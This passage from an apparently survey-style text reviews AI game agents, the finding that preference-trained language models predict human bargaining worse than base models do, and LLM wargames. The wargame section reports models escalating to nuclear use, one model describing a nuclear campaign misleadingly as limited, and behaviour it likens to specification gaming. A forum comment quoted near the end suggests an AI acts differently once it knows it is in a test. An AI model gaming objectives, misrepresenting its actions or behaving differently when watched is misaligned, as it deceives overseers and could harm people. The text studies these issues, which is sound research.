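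The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) warns that agents can behave in many different ways without reproducing the distribution of human play. Researchers still need to compare agents with recordings of people before claiming that the agents represent people.

### Resemblance and alignment

Sharma and colleagues treat the differences they found as evidence that their AI is not aligned with humans. If alignment means doing what the people concerned want, this conclusion also depends on the assumption that people want an AI to play as they typically do.

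Świechowski and Ślęzak describe a match in which a bot had two soldiers left against one enemy. One of the bot's soldiers was standing in the line of fire, and the bot shot through him to kill the enemy and win. People rarely do this, and many players would not want a teammate who did. A teammate who wanders off alone in *Bleeding Edge* is probably unwelcome too.

But typical play also includes behavior that few people would want an agent to copy. Jelley and colleagues note that an agent trained on everyone's recordings will also learn the "undesirable behaviors of novice or malicious players". In their jumppad experiment, people used all three jumppads, and so did the cloned agent. The researchers then supposed that a designer wanted it to use only the left one. They ranked its runs accordingly and trained it further with a reward model learned from these rankings. The agent learned to go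 left consistently, as the designer wanted, but this made its choices less like those of the human population.

The task was simple and a rule supplied the preferences, so the experiment does not show how well the method would work with a real designer's judgements. It does suggest that variety is useful during training. When the researchers tried to steer the agent to the right-hand jumppad instead, the agent reached it only about 40 percent of the time after roughly a day of play. Before this training, it had almost never reached that jumppad from the starting points on the right, so it rarely earned the reward it needed to learn. Extra training on its best runs solved the problem.

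Sharma and colleagues answer part of the objection. They acknowledge that alignment may require fine-tuning and human feedback as well as training a model to predict the next action. They also propose sorting recordings by style and training a separate agent on each style, which could help a designer leave out unwanted conduct. Someone would still have to decide which styles are desirable, because the map doesn't show that. Researchers could ask players which teammates they would play with again and see where those teammates fall on the map.

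## Repeated strategic games: do language models predict what people do?

The AI player in *Bleeding Edge* learned from recordings of people playing that one game. Language models learn from a much wider range of human writing, and researchers increasingly use them as stand-ins for human participants, as in the simulated rescue teams. But developers also train these models to give answers that people approve of, and people don't always act that way themselves.

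### How people should bargain and how they do

A descriptive account describes how people act, while a normative account describes how they should act, according to a theory of rational choice or to what they endorse. A bargaining game with invented numbers shows the difference.

Alice and Bob have three rounds to divide $100. Alice makes the offer in rounds one and three, and Bob in round two. Money loses a tenth of its value each round, and if they never agree, both get nothing. If both care only about money, they can work backwards from the end. In round three, Bob would accept a few cents, so Alice can keep almost the whole $100. In round two, she would then refuse anything below about $90, which leaves Bob about $10. That is worth about $9 in round-one money, so Bob should accept any opening offer above $9.

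Two people might play quite differently:

| Round | Offer | Bob's share in round-one money | Reply if players care only about money | Actual reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice offers Bob $20 | $20.00 | Accept | Bob refuses, because he finds the offer insulting |
| 2 | Bob offers Alice $50 | $45.00 | Refuse | Alice refuses |
| 3 | Alice offers Bob $30 | $24.30 | Accept | Bob refuses, because Alice turned down an even split |

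Both end up with nothing. Bob might have accepted $30 if Alice had offered it at the start, so nobody can predict his last reply from the offer alone.

The two kinds of normative standard can also conflict. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Under a theory of self-interest, players should defect in a single game, while many people would say that they ought to cooperate.

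### Predicting 10,050 decisions

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compares 120 pairs of openly available language models. Each pair has a base model, trained only to predict the next piece of text, and a version that the same developer trained further on human preferences. The paper calls the second version "aligned", which refers to the training, not to how well it worked.

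The models had to predict decisions that people had made in four families of repeated games. In bargaining, people accepted or refused offers much as Bob did. In persuasion, a buyer decided in each of 20 rounds whether to trust a seller who profited from every sale, even of a bad product. In negotiation, a buyer and a seller haggled over a price, and either could leave to trade with someone else. The fourth family was ten-round matrix games, in which a small table gives the payoffs. In these, 195 people played the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Battle of the Sexes. In the Battle of the Sexes, both players gain by choosing the same option, but each prefers a different one.

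All the opponents were language models. Participants in the matrix games knew they might face an artificial agent, while the other participants saw only a name such as "Alice". The data therefore show how people respond to a machine's offers, and games between two people might unfold differently.

For each decision, the researchers gave a model the rules and the game so far, ending just before the person's choice. They then recorded the probabilities the model assigned to the possible next words. If it assigns 0.54 to "accept", 0.36 to "reject" and 0.10 to all other words, its predicted probability of acceptance is 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.36) = 0.6. The researchers coded each acceptance as 1 and each rejection as 0, and calculated how strongly a model's predictions correlated with these numbers. The model with the higher correlation counted as the better predictor.

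They excluded a pair of models from a family of games if either gave the decision words less than 80 percent of the probability on average, or if both correlations were below 0.3. This left 235 of the 480 possible comparisons. The table also includes two tests without history, which used single matrix games and choices between two lotteries.

| Task | Human data | Base model better | Aligned model better |
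|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 1,788 decisions | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 3,180 decisions | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 1,182 decisions | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 3,900 decisions | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot matrix games | About 93,000 decisions in 2,416 games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 1,001 problems, about 30 people each | 28 | 62 |

Base models won 213 of the 235 comparisons in the repeated games. Without the exclusions, they won 380 and lost 100. The comparisons are not independent, since all the models predicted the same set of decisions and 32 of the 120 pairs belong to one family, Qwen. But the base models' advantage appeared across all 23 model families and tended to grow with model size.

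Even the models that did best in the comparisons did not predict people's choices accurately. The highest correlations in the repeated games were only about 0.4 to 0.5, and a correlation of 0.5 accounts for a quarter of the variation in those choices.

### Where the aligned models did better

The aligned models' advantage in the lotteries is credible because many base and aligned models predicted people's choices well, with correlations of 0.7 or more. However, several large Qwen base models predicted these choices better than their aligned versions did.

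The result for one-shot matrix games is harder to assess. Aligned models predicted people's choices better than unaligned models in all 12 types of game, and their predictions were closer to the Nash equilibrium, the set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. People's choices also correlated with this equilibrium (0.62), which fits the idea that aligned models do well where people follow normative theory. But the appendix lists correlations with human choices between −0.13 and 0.16 for every model, aligned or not. If those figures are right, neither kind of model could predict what people did. Shapira and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.

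The first round of the repeated games provides another test, because there is no history yet. In that round, the aligned models won by 61 to 32 in bargaining. They also led in negotiation (39 to 33) and persuasion (30 to 23), but chance could easily produce margins that small. From round two onwards, the base models won by 82 to 4 in bargaining, 56 to 1 in negotiation and 31 to 8 in persuasion. This comparison is useful because the people and the rules stay the same and only the history changes.

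### Why training for approval might change predictions

Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters reward cooperative, fair and polite answers, so the model comes to expect such conduct and underestimates bluffing and retaliation. In theory, a common form of preference training gives each response *x* a new probability proportional to

*π*₀(*x*) × exp(*r*(*x*)/*β*),

where *π*₀(*x*) is the base model's probability, *r*(*x*) is the reward, and a smaller *β* makes the reward count for more. Suppose the base model thinks Bob is equally likely to accept or refuse the final $30. If accepting earns a reward of 1, refusing earns 0 and *β* is 0.5, the trained model puts the probability of acceptance at about 88 percent.

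A general shift towards acceptance can't be the whole explanation, because adding the same amount to every prediction leaves a correlation unchanged. The aligned models must also have wrongly predicted which offers people would accept. In bargaining, the correlation was 0.39 for the base version of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters and −0.27 for the aligned version, so the aligned version tended to predict acceptance where people refused.

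"Normative" also has two meanings in this argument. In the explanation it means conduct that raters approve of, but in the evidence from one-shot games it means equilibrium play, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma is defection.

The researchers ruled out some simpler explanations. Base models still won about five comparisons for every one they lost when both versions received the same prompts, either in plain text or in the aligned model's chat format. They also won when the prompt told the models to predict what a participant had decided, or to act selfishly, so the aligned models were not just describing how they would play. If the extra training had simply damaged the aligned models, they should also have done worse on the lotteries, but they did not.

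Another possibility is that aligned models can predict how people behave, but their word probabilities don't reflect it. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found that models trained to follow instructions tend to repeat one answer when asked to play many different survey respondents. Asking the same model to describe the whole spread of answers in a single reply more than halved the error. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, likewise got better predictions from such models by asking for percentages than by reading word probabilities. Shapira and colleagues used only word probabilities, so they may have underestimated what the aligned models could predict. Repeating their test with stated percentages would show whether they did, and by how much.

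The tendency to cooperate may also predate preference training. The 2026 paper *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* traces cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma to a mechanism triggered by the words "Cooperate" and "Defect". The mechanism was already present in the base model, and further training only adjusted it. It stayed inactive when the two moves had neutral labels.

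### History or disagreement

*SimBench* suggests that whether the extra training helps depends on how much people agree. Hu and colleagues asked models to predict how a group's answers to single questions from 20 datasets would be distributed. Across 13 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, instruction tuning improved predictions by up to 40 points on a 100-point scale when people largely agreed. The benefit shrank as disagreement grew, and the base models did better on the most divisive questions. People may also disagree more after several rounds of bargaining than at the start, so disagreement could explain part of what Shapira and colleagues attribute to history. Researchers could separate the two by testing both kinds of model on late decisions where nearly everyone makes the same choice and on opening decisions where people are split.

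A much larger dataset casts doubt on whether the training helps even in simple settings. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants in psychological experiments. Base models predicted these responses better than further-trained models in nearly every comparison, and this advantage appeared in every domain. The average effect was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction tuning, but it rose from 0.02 for Qwen2 models to 0.16 for Qwen3.5 models.

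The two studies may be less contradictory than they seem. Binz and colleagues gave the models transcripts of entire sessions, so a model predicting a person's fiftieth answer could see the previous 49. Even a simple word test therefore includes a history of the person's answers, though it has no opponent who could provoke that person.

They also checked whether the trained models had merely become overconfident. If so, a model's most probable answer should have matched people's answers as often as before, but it did not. Giving the models a participant's age, nationality or diagnosis made almost no difference to predictions of what that participant would do.

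### Training on human choices

Further training can make a model better at predicting people if it is trained on what people do. Researchers made Centaur by training a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama on 10.7 million choices by more than 60,000 people. Binz and colleagues found that this training improved its predictions of behaviour in new experiments by 0.28 standard deviations. But Centaur has done worse than general assistants in some tests. On *SimBench*, where 0 is no better than assuming that all answers are equally common and 100 is perfect, Centaur scored 8.54 and the ordinary instruction-tuned Llama scored 16.56.

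*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared Centaur with stronger assistants, partly on records of economic games. When predicting a person's next move from earlier rounds, Claude Opus 5 was off by an average of 17.7 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and Centaur by 23.3. A capable assistant may therefore predict better than a weaker model trained on behaviour. This weighs against the advice of Shapira and colleagues to prefer base models for repeated games, but it does not refute their result, because nobody outside Anthropic can test the base version of Claude.

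The assistants did worse at reproducing how much people differ. Averaged over nine tasks, the spread of Claude Opus 5's predictions was 53 percent of the human spread, compared with 93 percent for Centaur. Huang and colleagues then trained two open models on a broader mix of experiments, surveys and research literature. This training improved predictions of individuals by 4 to 12 percent and predictions of the whole population's answers by 46 to 63 percent.

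How well such models handle a new game is still uncertain. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) found that a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match a reproduction of Centaur on new participants in familiar experiments, but larger models did better on unfamiliar experiments. Pirolli (2025) objects in *Not Even Wrong* that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition. That may not matter to someone who only needs a realistic practice opponent. It matters more to a designer who changes the rules, because a model that fits past choices does not explain them in a way that would help predict how people will respond.

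### What this means for simulated participants

Suppose a company tests an automated negotiator on simulated customers who accept most of its low offers. Real customers might refuse those offers and bargain harder afterwards, in which case the simulation would be wrong about the first reply and every later round that depends on it. An AI partner that practises with these simulated customers would have much the same problem as the Overcooked agents that had trained only with skilled copies of themselves. Crisis games in which language models take the place of officials carry the same risk.

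Switching to base models only partly solves the problem. Shapira and colleagues had to end their prompts with a half-finished data field, because the base models assigned little probability to the decision words when the wording was looser. None of the models in their pairs had more than 72 billion parameters, and developers rarely release base versions of their strongest models. Researchers also need to check any model they choose against human games with the same rules and number of rounds, because a good match in round one is weak evidence of a good match in round ten.

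### How people and AI agents learn from repeated play

People's play also changes because they get better at a game. In *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning*, Guo, Ju and colleagues (2026) recorded 709 games by 32 participants. The participants, who included master's and doctoral students, reported no recent experience with the game they played. Twelve played Four in a Row, 11 played Othello on a small board, and 9 played CircleCat, in which the player places walls to stop a cat from reaching the edge.

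Each game has a tempting move that is often bad. In Othello, beginners like to flip as many discs as possible, which can leave them with few good moves later. In CircleCat, they block the cell nearest the cat and leave other escape routes open. The researchers used a solver or a scoring program to rate every legal move. They calculated how often a player avoided the tempting move when it was clearly inferior, and how much better the player's moves were than the tempting ones on average.

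The typical player improved on these measures within about ten games. From their first three games to their last three, all 12 Four in a Row players chose the solver's best move more often, and all 9 CircleCat players got better at cutting off exits. The evidence is weaker for one of the Othello measures, which compares how many moves each side has available. Seven of 11 players improved on it, but if each player were equally likely to improve or get worse, at least seven would improve about 27 percent of the time.

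Guo and colleagues also had four AI agents play 128 games of each kind. These agents are built on language models and use experience from earlier games to guide later ones, without retraining the model. They sometimes improved for a while, but the gains were erratic and often disappeared. Some agents wrote down sensible principles, such as checking for threats, but did not apply them. Others misjudged where a piece would land in Four in a Row, an error that strategic advice would not fix.

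The human groups were small, and the study left out agents that train directly on a game, which can become far stronger than people. It also measured how the agents played, not how well they predicted people, and an agent that plays poorly might still predict people well. But a researcher who uses agents like those tested in place of human beginners should not expect them to improve as people do. By the tenth game, the people would probably have stopped falling for the tempting move, while the agents might still be making it.

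## Wargames: language models in the place of human players

A wargame puts people in the roles of commanders or political leaders in an imagined conflict, either to train them or to study how they decide. Some researchers now let language models play these roles. A crisis unfolds over several rounds of threats and replies. In repeated bargaining, this kind of history made many models poor predictors of people.

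### Teams, moves and rulings

Players usually form a Blue team for their own side, a Red team for the adversary and sometimes a Green team for other countries. They read a scenario that explains how the crisis began and what forces each side has. In each round, called a "move", every team discusses the situation and hands in its orders. A referee, or adjudicator, then decides what happens. Kayser-Bril, in *Where the army does not use AI*, describes the rules as loose, which means that much depends on the referee's military knowledge.

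Suppose Blue orders a destroyer to escort a convoy and Red orders its coastguard to block the same strait. The referee rules that two ships collide and several sailors die, and both teams start the next move from that outcome. A real game may need only a few such moves. *Toward Improved Theories of Victory in Conflicts with Nuclear Armed Adversaries* (2026), from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, describes a three-move game in which China had invaded Taiwan by the last move.

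After a wargame, the players explain their decisions in a debriefing. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, consider this essential because wargames are valuable for learning how and why people decide, as well as what they choose. Strategists rely on such games partly because no two countries have ever exchanged nuclear strikes, so there is no real case to study.

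A human wargame normally gets one or two runs with one group of players, according to Turn Zero's *Adapt the Doctrine, Not Just the Kit* (2026), a wargaming practitioner's essay. A language model can play the same scenario thousands of times with different starting conditions. This repetition reduces random error but not the model's bias, which League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, compare to a butcher's thumb on the scale that makes every weighing wrong by the same amount. If a model escalates in 60 percent of 1,000 games, the margin of error due to chance is only about three percentage points. But if human teams would escalate in 30 percent of games, the model's result still overestimates the human rate by 30 points.

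### 214 experts and three older models

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had people and language models play the same game separately. The 214 human players, in 48 teams, had academic, intelligence, military or government backgrounds. They acted as advisers to the US president during a confrontation near the Taiwan Strait between an American carrier group and many small Chinese militia vessels. The president's priorities, in order, were to protect American service members, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation.

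In the first move, each team set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers randomly varied what teams were told about the weapon's accuracy (high or low) and its crew's training (good or poor). By the second move, the weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties, whatever the team had recommended. The researchers also randomly varied whether China wanted to escalate or to preserve the status quo. Over the two moves, teams could choose from 21 actions, from diplomacy to an invasion.

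The researchers then gave the same material to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which much stronger models have since replaced. In each game, a single model wrote the discussion for a team of six, using backgrounds drawn from the real players. Each model played 80 games, ten for each combination of conditions.

| Measure | Experts | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions chosen about as often as by experts (of 21) | – | 16 | 10 | 9 |
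| Chance of aggression in move two after aggression in move one | 94% | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| Chance of aggression in move two after de-escalation in move one | 65% | 85% | 73% | 86% |

"About as often" means the difference was not statistically significant, but with only 48 human teams, the test could miss moderate differences. The count also weights all actions equally. GPT-3.5 matched the experts on the most actions, yet it was more likely than the newer models to fire at the Chinese vessels.

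The models were more warlike than the experts only in some choices. In the first move, all three chose to hold fire unless fired upon more often than the experts did. But GPT-4 and GPT-4o more often let the AI weapon select targets automatically, and in the second move all three models more often increased defence production.

The simulated players' discussions were less lifelike than their choices. They made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when the prompt required them to reach agreement through discussion. Describing everyone on a team as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath did not significantly change the actions. This is a serious weakness in a substitute for human players, because designers often want to know how different kinds of people would decide.

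The set-up of the simulation mattered more than these personalities. When the researchers had the models write longer discussions, the teams chose more aggressive actions. This brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the experts in aggression but further from the human average in the number of actions per game. Adding the president's priorities, which included avoiding escalation, made GPT-3.5 fire at the Chinese vessels more often.

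A team's first move did not change the situation it faced in its second, so the experiment could not show whether models and people would provoke each other into escalating. The more recent *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with human results over several rounds in four simulations of real crises, with a fixed list of actions. The models' choices resembled people's at first but diverged in later rounds. The models' explanations focused on stability, coordination and reducing risk, and contained little reasoning about how to defeat an opponent.

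Experts can also judge realism. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes an Arctic game between NATO and Russia that tested whether an AI adversary could pursue coherent aims over several turns and behave in ways specialists would recognise as realistic. This test suits a practice opponent, but an AI adversary can seem realistic in one game and still choose war far more often than people would over a hundred games.

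### Measuring escalation

A language model can give a cooperative explanation for an unrestrained choice. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers. In one game, GPT-5.2 chose an "Expanded Nuclear Campaign" and described it as controlled and strictly limited to military targets in the disputed area.

Payne ran 21 games. On each turn, both leaders chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Each announced an intended action and then secretly chose a real one, so they could bluff. The software scored every option for severity, but the models saw only verbal descriptions. The table shows how often each model reached each of four levels, as a share of the 14 times it played a side.

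| Model | Nuclear signalling (125 or more) | Tactical nuclear use (450 or more) | Strategic nuclear threat (850 or more) | Strategic nuclear war (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* gives the more widely quoted figure of tactical nuclear use in 95 percent of games. A game counts if either side reaches that level, which 32 of the 42 sides (76 percent) did. The scale may inflate both figures, because threatening a strategic attack scores 850 and using a tactical weapon scores 450. If Payne counted every score of 450 or more, a leader who only threatened a strategic attack would count as having used a weapon.

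GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. Its median peak score was 175 in open-ended games and 900 in games with a deadline. It reached the tactical level in 17 percent of open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Payne acknowledges that only particular scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the difference.

Eight of the 30 options involved giving something up, and no model picked any of them in about 650 choices. The mildest option the models chose was to return to the starting position, which they did 45 times. Payne suggests that training may have made escalation easier to learn than surrender, or that the models may have treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. He did not have people play the same game, so the study cannot show whether they would have conceded more.

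### A border dispute with and without an objective

League and Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore, expected similar results when they had AI players take the roles of Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed nations whose long-standing border dispute had turned into a military crisis. Players wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a list. League and Dawson ran three versions a few times each.

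| Version | What the designers changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Original crisis | Nothing; both players set their own goals | No war, though there were nuclear demonstrations |
| Stronger Red | Red received new tactical nuclear weapons | No war and no demonstrations |
| Red with an objective | Red had to resolve the dispute on its own terms | Nuclear weapons used |

An instruction to win the dispute led to war, while the extra weapons did not. League and Dawson therefore propose that escalation depends on the objectives a game sets rather than on a general disposition of the models. An instruction to settle a dispute on one's own terms rules out many compromises, so the player may have used nuclear weapons to follow the instruction. The designers had not told Red to seek a settlement short of nuclear war. If they wanted it to, this behavior is close to specification gaming.

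League and Dawson don't know why their players were more restrained than Payne's. They had few runs, and their game differed from Payne's in at least two ways: players could set their own goals and write any move they liked. They also don't name the model they used, so the model may also have differed.

Payne's results suggest that a menu with nuclear options isn't enough by itself to make a model use them. GPT-5.2 had the same 30 options in every game but rarely reached the tactical nuclear level without a deadline. Such a menu could still make nuclear use more likely when the model is losing.

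### Separating the possible causes

Panda and Reddie attribute the models' escalation largely to their training data. The classic works on nuclear strategy deal with making threats and showing resolve, and far fewer texts explain how to end a nuclear war or accept defeat. The data also gives a distorted record of what leaders think, because governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, to make deterrence credible, while officials discuss their doubts in private.

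This explanation is plausible, but the other parts of a game can also push players towards escalation.

| Possible source | How it could cause escalation | What to change in a test |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Texts about threats outnumber texts about compromise | Train a copy of an open model on accounts of de-escalation and replay the game |
| Prompt | It gives the player an objective or a reckless personality | Remove the objective or personality |
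| Scenario | A deadline makes waiting equivalent to losing | Keep the crisis the same but remove the deadline |
| Format of moves | A list suggests nuclear options that a player might not have considered | Let players write their own moves |
| Adjudication rules | The referee rewards threats or punishes concessions | Apply different rulings to the same moves |

Payne's design included several of these at once. The game described one of the leaders to the models as "unpredictable", which may partly explain why Gemini presented its own unpredictability as a strategy when it played him. To represent accidents, the software also sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more severe one, never a milder one. These accidents happened in 86 percent of the games and led to both of GPT-5.2's strategic nuclear wars.

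The language of the prompt could matter too. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) examines whether cultural associations in a language such as Japanese can strengthen a model's restraint. If they do, the effects of the prompt and the training data partly overlap, because the prompt's language affects which parts of the training data influence the answer.

League and Dawson propose an experiment that would keep one fixed version of one model and one scenario, and vary the two factors they could not separate. This gives four kinds of game. The table gives invented numbers for how often these games might involve nuclear use.

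| | Players write their own moves | Players choose from a list |
|---|---|---|
| Players set their own goals | 5% | 15% |
| The game sets the goal | 65% | 75% |

In this example, a set goal adds 60 percentage points whichever format the players use, and a list adds 10 points whoever sets the goals. If the bottom right figure were 95 percent instead, the list would add 10 points without a set goal and 30 points with one, so the two causes would reinforce each other. League and Dawson expect to need a few hundred runs. With 300 games divided equally, the goal's effect in the original example would be unmistakable, but the list's effect would be barely distinguishable from chance.

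The experiment would not test the effect of the training data, because it uses the same model throughout. Panda and Reddie could still be right even if the goal had a large effect, since the goal might explain when a model escalates, and the training data might explain why it turns to nuclear weapons instead of negotiation. To test this, researchers would need to compare differently trained models in the same four kinds of game.

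Human teams should play all four versions too. If experts also used nuclear weapons whenever their instructions were to win, the high rate would be evidence about the game more than about AI. League and Dawson's wider plans include comparisons with human play, but this first experiment does not.

### What model play can say about people

Panda and Reddie call it a "category error" to treat games between language models as wargames. In their view, a wargame is a way to study human judgement under pressure, and a game without people provides data only about the models. They would rather have AI draft scenarios, help referees and search the notes afterwards for moments when players' stated reasons did not match their decisions.

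Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, adds that real players hold grudges, like some teammates more than others and forget things. A model has more knowledge than any official and no personal history with the other players. Designers can imitate some of these human traits. Payne's software, for example, made older events fade from the models' memory, except for major betrayals. But Payne chose that rule himself, and Cohen points out that it is unclear what people forget in a wargame and how much.

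Supporters of AI players can reply that games with human players also represent real decisions imperfectly. ARI's *Wargaming Needs AI. The Department of War Isn’t Ready* describes a hypothetical Pentagon game in which the invited generals and undersecretaries send substitutes. League and Dawson argue that AI systems will probably advise real leaders, so their behaviour in a crisis is worth studying for its own sake. They want to define wargames to include any decision-maker, human or not.

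Language models' play can sometimes agree with human exercises. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* reports simulations in which nuclear use was usually limited and stalemates were more common than victories. In earlier tabletop exercises with people, the analyst had reached similar conclusions about when nuclear use is most plausible. The agreement is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than a comparison by separate teams would be, because the same analyst interpreted both. Payne's games, by contrast, all had a winner, so the design of a simulation may largely determine how its wars end.

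How much the dispute matters depends on the game's purpose. A planner looking for moves nobody has considered can use an unrealistic player, because experts can examine any surprising idea afterwards. Turn Zero's practitioner suggests exploring the range of outcomes this way before the human game begins. Someone who wants to know how likely a president is to authorise a nuclear strike needs players who decide as presidents do, and running a model thousands of times doesn't make it decide like one.

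Even exploration can cover a narrower range of possibilities than the number of runs suggests. League and Dawson ran a set of Napoleonic games in which France always invaded Russia in 1812, regardless of earlier events in the game. The model seemed to be reproducing the historical record. A thousand such games would differ in many ways, but France would invade Russia in all of them.

### The Mindgame tournament

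The US Marine Corps is using AI as an opponent for human players instead of a substitute for them. *Military service members to square off against AI in ‘Mindgame’ tournament* (Harper, 2026) describes an online competition that the Corps announced in October 2026. Service members, government civilians and defence contractors could apply to fight an AI-controlled adversary in simulated battles involving drone swarms and carrier groups. Participants play through Marine Corps University using the wargame software Command Professional Edition, and the best players win prizes.

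The adversary, from the company Strategy Robot, uses computational game theory to generate possible plans, evaluate how an opponent might answer them and adjust as the battle develops. It is not described as a language model, but a separate review tool does use one. After a game, players can discuss their records with this tool to find weaknesses in their decisions, much as people could question GPT-4 about an AI teammate in Lincoln Laboratory's Minecraft tool.

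The tournament was due to run from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027, and the Marine Corps had published no results by 5 December. The results should show whether the AI can beat military players at this kind of battle. They will be less useful for predicting how a real enemy would fight, because an AI built to find strong moves need not share a human commander's habits or fears. Winning a simulated naval battle also requires different judgement from deciding whether to start a war.

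The review tool could be harder to evaluate than the adversary. Players will improve with practice even if the tool's advice is useless, and the most motivated players may use it most. The organisers could give a randomly chosen half of the players access from the start and the rest access only later, and compare how quickly the two groups improve against the same opponent.

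## Does behaviour in a game predict behaviour outside it?

Critics of AI wargames doubt that planners can predict what officials would do from how language models play. A similar doubt applies to games with human players, who may behave differently outside the game. In 2022 the company Encultured AI announced a plan that depended on results from a game holding up outside it.

### A popular game as a safety test

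Andrew Critch, a mathematician who works on AI risk, has been chief executive of Encultured since December 2021, according to The Org's *Andrew Critch*. To test whether AI systems can get along with people, the company needed many participants. It first thought of paying them, then decided to offer something they would want anyway. It considered farming tools, social media, tutoring, therapy and healthcare before choosing a video game. Players pay for what they find fun, so the company expected earning money and treating people well to mostly go together. A game can also simulate physical help while avoiding the privacy rules that make health data hard to collect.

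Once the game became popular, researchers would let experimental AI systems join it. If a system spoiled the fun, by destroying what people had built or by subtly changing how players treated one another, Encultured would conclude that nobody should let it act on its own in the real world. The company hoped to eventually challenge leading AI laboratories to make their systems play in ways that people would end up endorsing.

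Bad behaviour in a game is stronger evidence of how a system will behave elsewhere than good behaviour is. A system that ruins the game has misread or ignored what people wanted, while one that plays pleasantly has shown only that it can do so in this game, with people watching. Bad behaviour is still ambiguous, because someone who burns down a neighbour's house in Minecraft probably wouldn't burn down a real one, and an AI system may also treat virtual property differently from real property.

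One reader on LessWrong, an online forum about AI and rationality, wrote that once an AI system realises it is in a game, there is little reason to expect it to act the same way in reality. The reader argued that members of the public would not try to hide the game from the system, and that a small group of experts would produce too little data. Another reader asked whether behaviour in a game is relevant to alignment methods that must still work for much more capable systems. Others objected that game companies have an incentive to make games addictive, or warned that an AI able to bargain with players could become dangerous without close monitoring.

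One commenter thought there was about an 80 percent chance that the company would give up within a year and advised it to build AI for existing games instead. Others replied that the team included Brandon Reinhart, who had spent 12 years at the game studio Valve.

Encultured later moved into healthcare, its second choice in 2022. The Org dates Critch's role at a company called HealthcareAgents from January 2024, and Encultured's *Client waitlist form for patients & clinicians interested in AI-assisted healthcare* presents Encultured as the parent company. The game apparently never came out, so nobody has tested the plan. Its failure to appear is weak evidence about whether the objections to the plan's logic were right, because companies abandon games for many reasons.

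### Why people may act differently in a game

Mistakes in a game have minor consequences, so players may take risks they would avoid at work. Volunteers may also differ from the people whose behaviour researchers want to predict, and players who return for a hundred sessions differ from those who try a game once.

Designers also leave out details that experienced people may rely on. Research on chess players since the 1970s, and later on athletes, has found that much of an expert's advantage comes from recognising patterns almost without effort. An air traffic controller who can hear trouble in a pilot's voice loses that advantage in a game that shows only dots on a map. The controller might then play no better than a student, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that students are good stand-ins for controllers.

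Because of these problems, a game may give a poor estimate of how often people do something, but it can still show correctly which of two designs works better. Suppose researchers add a confirmation light to the buttons in the invented ward game, and the share of beds at which players press twice falls from 80 to 20 percent. On a real ward, where nurses are busier, the same light might reduce it from 30 to 10 percent. The game would greatly exaggerate how often people press twice but correctly show that the light helps. The comparison can also be wrong, for example if nurses on a bright, busy ward never notice the light.

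### From novices to experts

At a 2013 panel, Erik Schlicht, a cognitive scientist at Lincoln Laboratory, asked how researchers could use data from novices in a simple simulation to predict what people do in the real operational setting. Serious Games Market's *Serious Games At MIT Lincoln Lab* (2013) also reports that, according to his colleague Timothy Dasey, the laboratory needs such data because hardly anyone records real decisions digitally. This also makes the games hard to validate, because researchers have few records of real decisions to compare with those made in a game. According to Adam Norige, the laboratory's designers aimed for games that were "plausible" rather than fully realistic.

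Schlicht, Lee and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the behavior of interacting humans by fusing data from multiple sources*, had already proposed a partial answer, which was to combine many cheap records from novices with a few expensive ones from experts. Their example is an encounter between two aircraft on a near-collision course. Each pilot makes a single decision, how far to turn, and wants both to stay clear of the other aircraft and to keep to the original heading. The pilot scores a possible turn as

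*w* × (distance between the aircraft) − (1 − *w*) × (size of the turn),

where *w* is the weight the pilot gives to keeping apart. The pilot estimates where the other aircraft is, considers a number of random turns and picks the one with the best expected score.

The realistic version of the game has cockpit instruments and a view out of the window, while the simpler version has only the view. The estimate of the other aircraft's position has a standard deviation of 900 feet in each direction with the view alone, and about 500 feet with the instruments as well.

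Schlicht and colleagues compared two ways of using the records. The averaging method predicts a turn from the turns that pilots made in similar encounters, and judges similarity partly by what novices would probably do. The modelling method infers the pilots' weights from the recorded turns, then simulates new encounters with those weights. They tested both methods on encounters in which the aircraft approached from angles that were not in the records.

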